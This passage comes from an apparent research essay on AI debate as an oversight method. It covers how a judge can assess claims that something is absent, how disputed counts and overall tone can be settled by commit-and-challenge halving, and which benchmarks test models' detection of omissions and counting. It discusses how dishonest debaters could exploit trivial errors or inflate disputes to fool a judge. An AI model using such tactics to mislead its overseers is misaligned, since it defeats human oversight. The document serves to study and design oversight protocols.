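A judge who follows the formula has to consider how thorough the search was. The judge in a debate may well be an AI system, and Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Absence Is Evidence* that three fairly small models often fail to do this.

Min and colleagues built 2,500 pairs of cases in which the question and the visible facts are the same and only the completeness of the source changes. In one example, the question is whether any paper at a conference has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the right answer is no. If it holds the top 20 results of a keyword search, or a complete index of the main track alone, the right answer is that nobody can tell from the list.

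With no special instructions, the models answered no in 37%, 41% and 76% of the cases where the evidence was incomplete. They did worst when they had to infer how complete the source was from its type alone. In those pairs, they handled the complete source correctly at least 82% of the time and the incomplete one at most 28% of the time, so they were usually answering no whether or not the source was complete. Instructions mostly reduced one error but increased another. Telling the Qwen model to answer "unknown" when in doubt cut its unjustified noes from 27% to 13%, but it then failed to say no in 31% of the cases where no was right, up from 13%.

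An opponent's search is more like the top 20 results than the official index. An AI judge with this habit would treat every silent opponent as if d were 1. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5, all well below the strongest available. However, proposals for debate generally assume that the judge is weaker than the debaters. Nobody argued with the models in these tests, whereas an opponent in a debate could point out that he had no turn left or had searched for only one word. The test also allowed only two answers, so a judge who correctly puts absence at 91% would have to reply "unknown".

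### Asking a model what is missing

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI systems notice gaps without being told what to look for. Models were given an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and were asked for the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks used poems, sequences of numbers and lists of changes to computer code from the website GitHub. Original and copy together averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), which is short by current standards. A simple program could solve every task by comparing the two versions.

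They scored answers by F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model listed with the share of its listed lines that were missing. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on, averaged 71.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning averaged 69.6%, GPT-4.1 49.3% and Mixtral-8x7B 14.7%. The code was hardest, with no model scoring above 40%. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, perhaps because one long gap is easier to fill in than many short ones.

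Fu and colleagues then ran the test the other way round on three models, adding lines at the same rate and asking which ones were new. F1 scores rose by 57 percentage points on average:

| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, lines removed | 73.5% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Poems, lines added | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Code, lines removed | 35.7% | 31.3% | 29.0% |
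| Code, lines added | 97.1% | 92.1% | 86.2% |

This comparison exaggerates the difference. The added lines were about Harry Potter, and the models' instructions included this fact, so a model could pick them out without looking at the original. A passing remark about fire doors in a hospital report is much harder to spot.

Their explanation is that these models use attention, in which each step of the computation finds relevant pieces of the input through an index entry, or key, for each piece. A deleted line has no key to match. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the marker also shows the model where to look.

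All these models date from early 2025 or before. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested newer ones on a related task. They showed a model 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and asked it either to list every word that fits or to say yes or no to each word in turn. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 scored an F1 of 0.67 when it listed and 0.93 when it judged one word at a time, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.88 and 0.96. With reasoning on, a model can go through the words one by one before it answers. GPT-5.1's gap then nearly disappeared, with a score of 0.98 on both tasks, and Opus scored slightly lower.

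AbsenceBench tasks also have a simple rule that a model can apply line by line, so the benchmark's scores probably understate what current reasoning models can do. There is no such rule for writing tests that accept every correct computer program. On that task, reasoning narrowed the gap for Opus but didn't help GPT-5.1.

Chen and colleagues also planted errors in lists and had models review them. The models caught words that didn't belong six to seven times as often as they caught missing words. They caught words that didn't belong 30 percentage points more often than they raised the same objection to a flawless list. For missing words the difference was 9 points, which may be luck. A reviewer has to think of a missing word before checking it, whereas a wrong word is already on the list.

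### Clinical notes with a fact removed

The lists and poems test whether a model can spot gaps in wording, while Fox and colleagues tested gaps in meaning, which are closer to what a judge of a long report would face. Some doctors now use AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the note, and a second model often checks the draft against the transcript. In published human audits of these notes, omitted facts made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

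To test whether the checking models detect errors, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a complete note and a copy with one error. In 298 pairs the error was a missing fact, such as an allergy, and in the other 202 it was something added or altered. Even the person who removes a fact from a text can find it difficult to be sure that the fact is gone. In 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact, a panel of AI models accepted 71 of the results and rejected the other 55, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

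They then tried eight versions of an AI judge, which differed in what they asked it to check, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. They measured how often each version scored the flawed note below the complete note it was paired with, where random guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

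In practice a judge sees a single note, with no matching note to compare it with. In this setting, the version that ranked pairs best flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be chance. Versions that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. Neither rewording the instructions nor searching automatically for better ones produced a usable detector. A judge built on a Gemini model did somewhat better on single notes, catching about 20% of omissions with at most 3.6% false alarms, but it too was far better at spotting additions.

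People may not share this weakness. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues describe, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, between a quarter and a third of each. That experiment used a different task and different texts, so it is only weak evidence.

### From an open question to a closed one

The question "Is anything missing?" is open because it doesn't specify what the judge should look for. A closed question, such as "Does the note record the patient's allergy to clindamycin?", gives the judge one fact to check. Fox and colleagues recovered part of the lost detection by replacing the open question with many closed ones. One method extracts the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note, grades how serious each omission would be, and then checks the note for each fact separately. It raises a flag if any fact graded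 critical is missing. The other method instructs a single model to list the facts and then check them, with enough room to reason through the whole list.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, version best at ranking pairs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps: list, grade, check each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One model told to list and then check | 36.9% | 6.2% |

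The separate-steps method still missed most notes with an omission, partly because it ignores any fact it hasn't graded critical. When the researchers let it flag less serious omissions too, it caught 59.0% of the notes with omissions, but it also flagged 35.7% of the complete notes, because a good note leaves out many minor facts. The 24.6% is therefore a poor guide to how accurately a model answers one closed question, since it also depends on which facts the model lists and how it grades them.

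A further test separated the effect of the list of facts from that of the closed questions. A judge with neither scored 0.57 at telling flawed notes from their twins. The score rose to 0.63 when the judge was given the list but still asked for one overall score, and to 0.79 when it was asked for a separate verdict on each fact. Averaging the verdicts into one score for the note caught only 7.6% of omissions, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. Flagging a note whenever a single critical fact was missing caught 20.6%, with the same false alarm rate of 2.1%. A judge in a debate has the same reason to rule on the one disputed passage rather than on his general impression of the report.

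These figures come from notes with one artificial gap each, and the researchers defined completeness themselves. On 261 notes from commercial products, the separate-steps method flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those in which an earlier review had found nothing wrong. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the review missed.

A debate about an absence claim starts from a closed question. The debater has named fire safety, and her opponent has to find a passage about it, which exists if he is right. The poor scores on open questions are therefore no reason to expect a low d. The high scores for spotting added lines are mildly encouraging, although searching for a paraphrase is harder. If the claim concerns an exact word, a program can search for it. When Chen and colleagues asked models to write their rule as a short program instead of listing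 the words, the programs picked out the right words almost perfectly.

The weakness on open questions matters when the debate is about whether a document is complete. Suppose Alice says that the hospital report covers everything an inspection should cover. Bob can turn this into a closed question by naming one thing the report leaves out, such as the storage of medicines. Alice now has to quote a passage about medicines. If she can't, the judge weighs her failure to quote one by the same formula, with d as the probability that she would have found one. But Bob first has to notice the gap, which the models in these studies did badly. He will do better if he checks the report against each item in the inspectorate's published standards. If there are no standards, he has to draw up his own list, which will leave out anything he doesn't think of.

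A closed question also has to be narrow enough to identify the problem. In 57 of the test pairs, Fox and colleagues had removed a fact's main statement but a full restatement remained, usually under a different heading. The method with separate steps flagged none of these notes, and the single model flagged four. Suppose a note's allergy section omits clindamycin, but the treatment plan says to avoid it because of an allergy. If Bob claims that the note never records the allergy, Alice can quote the plan and rightly win. But a doctor who checks only the allergy section could still prescribe the drug. To raise that problem, Bob has to claim that the allergy section doesn't list clindamycin, which the judge can check by reading that section.

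## Counts and frequencies

The claim that exactly 23 passages of the hospital report record a complaint combines two claims, that at least 23 do and that at most 23 do. Alice can prove the first with 23 quotes. The second is an absence claim, that none of the other 41 passages records a complaint, and no number of quoted complaints can prove it.

Speakers often leave out "at least" or "at most", and listeners guess which is meant from the purpose of the sentence. If a patients' group writes that the report records 20 complaints, to show that the hospital is failing, the point stands even if there are really 23. If the hospital's lawyer writes the same sentence to show that complaints were rare, three more would weaken the point. The judge should therefore ask which version a debater means before anyone counts. "At least 20" and "at most 23" can both be true, so two debaters who make these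 claims may not disagree.

Suppose Alice says the count is exactly 23 and Bob says it is exactly 20. The budget of eight passages is too small to settle this with quotes, since refuting either number takes at least 21.

### Halving the disputed part

Alice can instead split her total. She states how many complaints she counts in passages 1–32 and how many in 33–64. The software checks that the two numbers add up to 23 and locks them. Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one passage is left. With 64 passages this takes six splits. In the example below, the report really has 20 complaints:

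| Split | Alice's subtotals | True subtotals | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 in 1–32, 11 in 33–64 | 10 and 10 | 1–32 |
| 2 | 5 in 1–16, 7 in 17–32 | 5 and 5 | 17–32 |
| 3 | 4 in 17–24, 3 in 25–32 | 3 and 2 | 25–32 |
| 4 | 2 in 25–28, 1 in 29–32 | 1 and 1 | 25–28 |
| 5 | 1 in 25–26, 1 in 27–28 | 1 and 0 | 27–28 |
| 6 | 1 in 27, 0 in 28 | 0 and 0 | 27 |

The judge reads passage 27, which says that volunteers serve tea at three o'clock. It contains no complaint, so Alice loses.

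She could not have avoided this by splitting her total differently. Her total is 3 too high, so the errors in the two halves have to add up to 3 and can't both be zero. At every later split, if her number for a range is wrong, her number for at least one half of it is wrong too, so Bob can follow the error down to a single passage. This is commit and challenge, spread over several turns.

The list of running totals described earlier needs only one challenge, but Alice has to write 64 entries. Halving takes 12 subtotals and six exchanges. To use fewer exchanges, she can split the report into more parts each time. If it has eight chapters of eight passages, she gives a subtotal for each chapter, Bob picks a chapter, and she then gives a number for each passage in it, which takes two exchanges in total. Even a text of a million passages needs only 20 halvings.

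Bob's win shows only that the report doesn't have 23 complaints. If it has 21, both debaters are wrong, but Bob still wins when Alice has to split her total. To test Bob's count of 20, the debaters have to swap roles.

Alice can also lose when her total is right. Suppose there are 23 complaints, 12 in the first half and 11 in the second, but she writes 13 and 10. Her errors cancel in the total, but Bob can pick either half and trace the error down to a passage she got wrong. A claimant is safe only if all her subtotals are right.

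### Comparing two complete lists

In another version, each debater labels every passage as a complaint or not, without seeing the other's labels. The software compares the lists, and the judge reads only the passages on which they differ. Suppose Alice marks 23 complaints and Bob marks 20, with 18 marked by both. Alice alone has then marked five passages, and Bob alone has marked two. The judge reads these seven, which fits the budget of eight. If he finds a complaint in three of them, the total is 21.

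This method produces a number even when both debaters are wrong, and a debater who labels one passage carelessly loses only that passage, not the whole debate. The judge's workload depends on how many passages the debaters label differently. If their totals are 23 and 20, their labels must differ on at least three passages but could differ on dozens, in which case the judge can read a random sample of the disputed passages.

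The judge never reads the passages on which the debaters agree, so he won't notice an error they share. Debaters who want different totals have no reason to agree on a false label, but two copies of the same model may misread a passage in the same way. The judge could use his eighth passage to check a random agreed label, although a single check would miss most shared errors.

The lists should contain an explicit "no" for each passage without a complaint. If Alice listed only the 23 passages she counts, Bob could check each one for a false entry, but he would have to search the rest of the report unprompted to find a complaint she had left out. The models that Chen and colleagues tested were much worse at noticing missing words than wrong ones. A label such as "passage 12: no complaint" gives Bob a specific statement to check.

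### What counts as one complaint

Both methods assume that everyone counts the same things. A passage may contain three complaints, so "23 complaints" and "23 passages that record a complaint" can be very different claims. A complaint may also begin at the end of passage 26 and finish in passage 27. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) describes a model trained to read long documents in pieces, which can cut an item in two. Each item belongs to the piece in which it starts, and whoever handles that piece reads on until the item is complete. Debaters could adopt the same rule.

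Repetition is harder to deal with. Suppose the report describes one patient's complaint about noise in passage 12 and returns to it in passage 50. Each half of the report contains one complaint, but so does the whole report. The proof that a wrong total means a wrong count for at least one half no longer works, because it relies on the two counts adding up to the total.

Real texts often repeat themselves in this way. In *OOLONG*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) tested models on transcripts of a role-playing game in which players may discuss one spell for many turns, bring it up again hours later or decide afterward that it was never cast. In *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had to count the datasets or methods mentioned in a set of research papers, which required first merging duplicates from different papers.

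The debaters can make the counts add up correctly by counting each complaint only where the report first mentions it. Passage 12 then counts as one and passage 50 as zero. But calling something in passage 50 a first mention means claiming that no earlier passage mentions the same complaint, which is another absence claim. If Alice counts passage 50, Bob points to passage 12, and the judge has to read both and decide whether they describe the same complaint, which may not be obvious if neither names the patient.

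Some passages, like the remarks about cold soup, are borderline under any definition. Zhu and colleagues had a model label passages, and people then checked the labels that were not clearly negative, revising about 10% of the model's labels. At that rate, two or three of Alice's 23 complaints would change, nearly the whole difference between her and Bob. Zhu and colleagues therefore have their system look for ambiguities in a question and ask the user about them before searching.

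When the total depends on whether a borderline type of passage is counted, a single number hides what the debaters disagree about. "Eighteen complaints, plus five remarks about food" gives the judge more information than 23 or 20 does, and both debaters may be able to accept it.

### Reading passages at random

A judge can also estimate a share without any help from the debaters, by reading passages that the software picks at random. If he reads m passages and a share p of them record a complaint, the usual 95% margin of error is

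margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/m)

The margin is widest when p is one half. It is then about 10 percentage points either way with a sample of 100 passages and about 5 with 400, so halving the margin takes four times as much reading. The length of the text hardly matters as long as it is much longer than the sample. An official with ten thousand pages of disclosures learns about as much from 100 random pages as she would if there were a million.

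Reading a random sample can settle some claims that quotes can't, such as Menick and colleagues' example that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam". If two of 100 randomly chosen articles contain it, the true share is very probably below 8%. A program could count the articles that contain a single word, but sampling also works when someone has to understand each article, for example to judge whether it describes a medical use. Sampling can also estimate the average tone of a long text.

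Sampling is much less useful for telling similar numbers apart. In the hospital report, 23 complaints are 36% of the 64 passages and 20 are 31%, but a sample of eight has a margin of error of about 33 percentage points. The judge would have to read about 62 passages to narrow the margin to one and a half complaints either way, which is enough to separate 23 from 20.

If only one of the 64 passages mentions fire safety, a random sample of eight will include it 12.5% of the time. If four passages mention it, the chance of including at least one is 42%, and with 16 it is 91%. When 100 random pages of the disclosures contain no mention of a subject, the official can be 95% confident that it appears on fewer than about 3% of the pages. But 3% of ten thousand pages is 300, so she has good evidence that the disclosures rarely mention the subject and almost none that they never do.

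Sampling works better when the debaters have first narrowed their disagreement. Suppose they label all ten thousand pages. Alice marks 3,000 as recording a complaint and Bob marks 2,400. Both mark the same 2,250 pages, which leaves 750 that only Alice marks and 150 that only Bob marks. The official reads 100 of the 900 disputed pages at random and finds a complaint on 40. She estimates that 360 of the disputed pages record one, for a total of 2,610, with a margin of about 86 pages either way. If she had drawn her 100 pages from the whole set and found a similar overall share, the margin would have been about 860.

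The smaller margin depends on the agreed labels being right. The software also has to lock both lists before it draws the sample. Otherwise a debater could label the sampled pages honestly and lie about all the others. Even with locked lists, a debater who expects to lose can make the result less precise by disputing hundreds of labels he knows are correct, since more disputed pages mean a wider margin. A small penalty for each label the judge overturns would discourage this.

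### How well models count in one reading

Alice and Bob can use these methods only if they can count. Bertsch and colleagues built the Oolong benchmark to test this ability in AI systems. Its first part, Oolong-synth, joins many short texts into one document. The texts come from ten collections, including text messages that may be spam, news headlines and film reviews. Each text has a date and a user number but no category label. The model has to categorize every text and then answer questions such as how many messages are spam, which user sent the most, or whether a category became more common after a certain date. The documents range from about 1,000 to 4 million tokens.

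Answers that are labels, dates, users or comparisons have to be exactly right. For a number, the score is 0.75^|y − ŷ|, where y is the true number and ŷ is the model's answer. An answer off by one scores 0.75, and one off by ten scores 0.06. If the hospital report has 23 complaints, Bob's answer of 20 would score 0.42.

The second part, Oolong-real, uses the game transcripts, with fans' hand-made records of dice rolls and spells as the correct answers. These scores, out of 100, come from the October 2026 revision of the paper:

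| Model | Synth, 8K tokens | Synth, 32K | Synth, 128K | Real, 55K | Real, 175K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

If the hospital report's passages average 100 words, the whole report is about 8,000 tokens, which the best of these models handle fairly well. At 128,000 tokens, still a small part of ten thousand pages, none of them would be reliable in a debate about exact counts.

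The models mostly fail at keeping track of the items, and much less often at recognising them. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category next to every text, the scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. The gains were small partly because they had already removed every text that two weaker models both misclassified. They point out that one confusing item can spoil the answers to many questions. A real inspection report still contains borderline passages, such as one about cold soup, so the benchmark probably underestimates the trouble they cause.

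Some low scores come from questions the models didn't answer. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro ran out of space for reasoning on 45% of the questions in Oolong-synth. GPT-5.2 often refused, describing the task as impossible. At that length it attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. In a debate, a model that admits it can't count the complaints is less dangerous than one that invents a total, although the benchmark gives no credit for the admission.

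Newer models have improved, but they still make errors on long texts. Sandlund found that GPT-5.4's score on newly generated Oolong-synth questions fell from 0.72 at 10,000 tokens to 0.48 at 320,000. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64% on 50 questions of about 128,000 tokens each when the model read the whole text at once.

### Counting piece by piece

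A debater can work through a text in steps instead of reading it all at once. Pham and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol four sets of tools for doing this, and its score rose to between 70% and 86%. The highest score came from mini-swe-agent, a system in which the model handles the text as a file and can write short programs to process it. This was also the cheapest option, at $0.22 per question against $0.69 for reading the text directly. With only 50 questions, these percentages have margins of error of roughly 10 to 13 points, but every set of tools did better than direct reading.

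Zhang, Kraska and Khattab developed one of these methods in *Recursive Language Models* (2025). The long text is stored in a programming environment, and the model writes code that splits it up and sends the pieces to further copies of a model. On 50 Oolong tasks of 131,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 44 when it read the text directly, 56 to 58 with this method, and 36 with the method but without the extra copies. Zhang and colleagues saw one model without those copies fall back on keywords, which are a poor way to recognise a complaint.

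Lumer and Paul (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, went further and gave each entry, or small group of entries, to a separate agent with its own tools. With GPT-5, this system scored 81.4% on 199 Oolong-synth questions with texts of up to 4 million tokens, compared with 71.8% for an earlier system in which a single GPT-5 agent searched the text with programs. On questions with a numerical answer, however, the new system scored only 69.3%. Lumer and Paul blame the scoring rule for penalising small errors, but small errors matter in a debate about whether there are 23 complaints or 20.

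Dividing the work doesn't always help. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction of the method by Zhang and colleagues, found that the method raised DeepSeek v3.2's score on Oolong from 0% to 42.1% but lowered Kimi K2's from 86.6% to 60.0%. When the copies could make further copies, both models did worse because of formatting errors and repeated loops.

Sandlund's model divides the work in almost the same way as the debate about complaints. For questions where order doesn't matter, it hands half of its range to a copy of itself, which does the same, until each copy has a piece short enough to read. The copies then add the counts on the way back up. No copy sees more than 8,000 tokens. This fairly small model did about as well as GPT-5.4 at most lengths above 40,000 tokens, scoring 0.47 at 320,000, although each figure rests on only 30 questions. On the counting questions alone,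 it scored between 0.40 and 0.45 at every length. Sandlund attributes its losses on longer texts partly to accumulated mistakes in reading and adding.

A debater who counts in this way already has every subtotal that the halving procedure requires. The two debaters can compare their totals, then their halves, then their quarters, and find where they disagree without counting again. An opponent with his own subtotals is also in a good position to find the mistakes that build up in an unchecked total.

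### Good totals with little evidence

A roughly correct total doesn't prove that a debater has found the right passages. Zhu and colleagues show this with their benchmark, AGGBench, which has 362 questions such as "How many datasets are used for multi-hop question answering?" They based the questions on 45 research papers, then mixed these with unrelated papers and dropped questions that had become too vague. Of the 16,294 pieces of text in the enlarged collection, 178 (1.09%) contained evidence for any of the remaining questions. Reading at random would probably miss the evidence for a given answer. If 20 pieces support an answer, a random sample of 100 has only about a 12% chance of including any of them.

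They measured how much of the known evidence each system found and how far its count was from the truth. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the results were:

| System | Evidence found, 45 papers | Average error in count | Evidence found, enlarged collection | Average error in count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, without the papers | 0% | 3.9 | 0% | 3.7 |
| Simple search for similar passages | 4.2% | 3.5 | 0.8% | 2.3 |
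| Method by Zhu and colleagues | 62.3% | 2.7 | 21.1% | 3.2 |

In the enlarged collection, the simple search found almost no evidence but came closer to the right count than the method that found a fifth of the evidence. More than half of the 362 questions have an answer of five or fewer, so a low guess is often nearly right. A judge who sees only the totals can't tell whether a debater counted or guessed. If debaters must list the passages they counted, a guesser has to invent the list, and its errors are easy to challenge.

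Ordinary search systems find so little because they return a fixed number of passages that resemble the question. For the question "How many papers apply to the legal domain?", the simple search missed one relevant passage because it was worded so differently that it ranked too low. The method by Zhu and colleagues first filters by words such as "legal" and "law", then loosens or tightens the filter, and keeps the discarded text in case it has to return to it. With Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, the method found 49% of the evidence in the enlarged collection, with an average error of 2.9.

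That result is also a reason for caution about arguments from silence. If a large collection contains at most one counter-quote, and an opponent searching it this way would find each relevant passage about half the time, his failure to produce a counter-quote only doubles the odds that none exists. Counting is harder still, because he has to find all the relevant passages.

### An honest debater who miscounts

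Exact counts leave no room for small mistakes. A debater who labels each passage correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 53% chance of labeling 64 passages without a mistake. With ten thousand pages and 99.9% accuracy, she will make about ten errors on average, and her chance of making none is about one in 22,000. If one wrong label loses the debate, a dishonest opponent can beat an honest debater on almost any long text by pointing to a real but trivial mistake.

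Honest debaters can protect themselves against small miscounts by claiming a limit instead of an exact number. Suppose Bob counts 20 complaints but has overlooked one in passage 12, so the true total is 21. He is wrong and can lose if he claims exactly 20, but a claim of at most 22 is true and still contradicts Alice's 23.

The halving procedure also works for upper limits. Bob states the maximum number of complaints in each half, and the two limits may not add up to more than 22. If the true total were above 22, at least one half would exceed its limit, so a false claim still leads to a false limit on a single passage. Because Bob's claim is true, he can always choose limits that hold. He writes 11 for each half. Both limits are correct, even though he noticed only 10 of the 11 complaints in the first half.

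Alice now disputes passages 1–32. Bob has to divide his count of 11 between passages 1–16, which contain six complaints, and 17–32, which contain five. If he relies on his old count, which gives five for each half, he may add the remaining complaint to the wrong half and lose. If he rereads the 32 passages first, he may notice the complaint in passage 12 and write six and five. Each challenge gives him a shorter text to recount, and the models tested on Oolong counted short texts much better than long ones.

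## Overall tone and theme

Alice says the hospital report is critical overall, and Bob says it is favourable. If each can quote four passages, Alice can quote those on the "wholly unacceptable" wards, mould in a shower room, a nine-hour wait for pain relief and an unanswered letter. Bob can quote those on the kind nurses, a cheerful children's ward, a well-run pharmacy and a garden that patients love.

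All eight quotes are genuine, but the debaters could have shown the same ones whether the report had 60 harsh passages and four kind ones or the reverse. The judge should therefore not change his probability. He learns something only when a debater runs out of strong quotes. If Bob's fourth-best passage says only that the car park was adequate, kind passages are probably rare.

To do better, Alice and Bob have to agree on what "critical overall" means. It could mean that the critical passages outweigh the kind ones in total, or that the report as a whole expresses a critical attitude, regardless of how each passage reads on its own.

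### Tone as a weighted sum

On the first reading, every passage gets a rating, such as +1 for kind, −1 for critical and 0 for neither. Each rating has a weight, and the sign of the weighted total gives the verdict. Once the debaters agree on the scale and the weights, they are arguing about a count. As with complaints, the totals for the two halves of the report add up to the total for the whole, so the halving procedure leads the judge to a single passage with a wrong rating. A theme claim, such as that the report is mainly about staffing, works similarly if the debaters count the passages on each subject.

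But the choice of weights can decide the result. Suppose that in the hospital report the kind passages average 80 words and the critical ones 140:

| Passages | Number | All count equally | Weighted by words | Safety counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind, about safety | 2 | +2 | +160 | +6 |
| Kind, about other things | 24 | +24 | +1,920 | +24 |
| Critical, about safety | 12 | −12 | −1,680 | −36 |
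| Critical, about other things | 8 | −8 | −1,120 | −8 |
| Neither | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 64 | +6 | −720 | −14 |

The report is favourable if all passages count equally and critical under the other two rules, even though nobody disputes any of the ratings. Passages are often weighted by length. *Disparities in Peer Review Tone and the Role of Reviewer Anonymity* (2025) compares two ten-sentence reviews of scientific papers, each with two appreciative sentences. In one review, these sentences are brief praise such as "This article is well written", while in the other they discuss what the paper contributes. Counting sentences would make the reviews equally appreciative, so the study gives longer sentences slightly more weight.

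A debater who chooses the weights after reading the text can usually control the verdict. If a text has one positive passage and one negative one, a large enough weight on either will decide the total. Suppose instead that no passage may count more than r times as much as any other. Let P be the sum of the positive ratings and N the sum of the negative ratings without their minus signs. The weighting least favourable to the hospital gives every negative passage weight r and every positive passage weight 1, for a total of P − rN. The report is favourable under all permitted weightings only if P is greater than rN. Here P is 26 and N is 20, so the verdict can change once r reaches 1.3.

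Alice and Bob can use this to make claims that don't depend on exact weights. For example, the claim that the text is "critical, even if some passages count twice as much as others" is true when N is more than twice P, which the judge can check by counting.

The debaters also need to agree on how large a total must be before the text counts as critical. Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models*, compared several rules for combining the ratings of a news article's sentences. One rule subtracts the number of negative sentences from the number of positive ones and divides the result by the total number of sentences. Another divides it by the number of positive and negative sentences only. They called an article negative if its score was below −0.33. An article with 8 positive, 20 negative and 36 neutral sentences would score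 −0.19 by the first rule, which makes it neutral, and −0.43 by the second, which makes it negative.

A reasonable measure can still label articles badly if its cut-offs don't suit its scores. Two older indices that add up scores for single words correlated at about 0.7 with readers' ratings of the articles, not far below the 0.75 of the sentence-based rules. But their scores were nearly all close to zero, so the same cut-offs classified almost every article as neutral, and these labels matched readers' labels only 39% of the time.

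The software can check a passage's length and position, and the judge can read a disputed passage and rate it. Neither can tell from the text whether safety should count triple. The person who asked the question has to decide that, preferably before the debaters read the report.

### Tone that depends on the whole text

On the second reading, no sum of separate ratings gives the tone, because the rest of the text changes what each passage means. Suppose the report's chapter on surgery has these eight passages, slightly shortened:

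- The surgical wing has fine views over the river.
- Its car park is ample.
- The receptionist greeted us warmly.
- The operating theatre is painted a restful green.
- The surgeons arrived punctually for their interviews.
- Their certificates are beautifully framed.
- The coffee was excellent.
- We especially admired the new sign.

Every passage rates +1, so the chapter is favourable under any positive weights. But readers expect a chapter on surgery to discuss the operations, and because this one doesn't, they will conclude that the inspectors had nothing good to say about them. In a chapter on facilities for visitors, the same sentences would be sincere compliments.

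Äyräväinen, Hinds and colleagues (2025), in *Disambiguating sentiment annotation*, link this kind of ambiguity to the work of the philosopher Paul Grice. According to Grice, when a speaker plainly breaks a rule of conversation, such as the rule to be relevant, listeners look for an unstated meaning. Different listeners may settle on different meanings.

A closing reversal can have a similar effect. Suppose 63 passages praise a hospital's clean wards and plentiful staff, and the 64th mentions that most of the nurses had arrived from another hospital on the morning of the inspection. The last passage isn't harsh, but it suggests that the other 63 describe conditions staged for the inspectors, so someone who had rated the passages one by one would have to rate them again.

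The judge's chances depend on how much text it takes to show the effect. For the reversal, Alice needs to quote only the last passage and perhaps one of the kind ones. The surgery chapter requires all eight passages, which uses up both her budget and Bob's. Being allowed to add the surrounding context to a quote also helps when the irony becomes clear within a sentence or two. If the irony builds over the whole report, no excerpt within the budget will show it.

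Even then, Alice can divide her reading into claims that the judge can check. She can say that the praise for the coffee comes from the chapter on surgery, and that this chapter doesn't include the outcome of any operation. The second is an absence claim, which Bob can refute with one quote. If both claims survive, the judge still has to decide whether the inspectors meant the praise as an insult, which no passage will settle.

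### Ought's film reviews

The research organisation Ought tested whether people can judge claims about a text when each person sees only a small piece of the argument (*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, January 2020). The texts were Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations."

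The expert then built a tree of evidence for the claim, even if it was false. In a tree of depth 1, quotes support the claim directly. In a tree of depth 2, subclaims support the claim, and quotes support each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, attacked every step but could use only quotes.

Participants judged how likely a claim or subclaim was, given the evidence for that one step. They saw neither the review nor the other steps. If a step relied on quotes, they saw at most 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 of rebuttal. At least four people judged each step, and a tree failed if they found any of its steps unlikely.

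The claims alone gave nothing away. Participants who saw no evidence had a median confidence of 50% in both the true and the false ones, and when they had to choose, they were right about 20 of 51. With evidence they did better:

| Participants saw | False claims rejected | True claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 26 of 26 | 2 of 25 | 55% |
| Trees of depth 1 | 24 of 26 | 9 of 25 | 65% |
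| Trees of depth 2 | 24 of 25 | 10 of 24 | 69% |

These figures make the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, to accept few false claims. For trees of depth 2, they took almost the lowest judgement for each step and passed the step if that judgement was above 23%. With a more ordinary rule, which used the lower quartile of the judgements and a cut-off of 50%, accuracy fell to a little under 60%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Participants disagreed so widely about single steps that small changes to the rule changed the results. Ought also couldn't show that depth 2 was better than depth 1.

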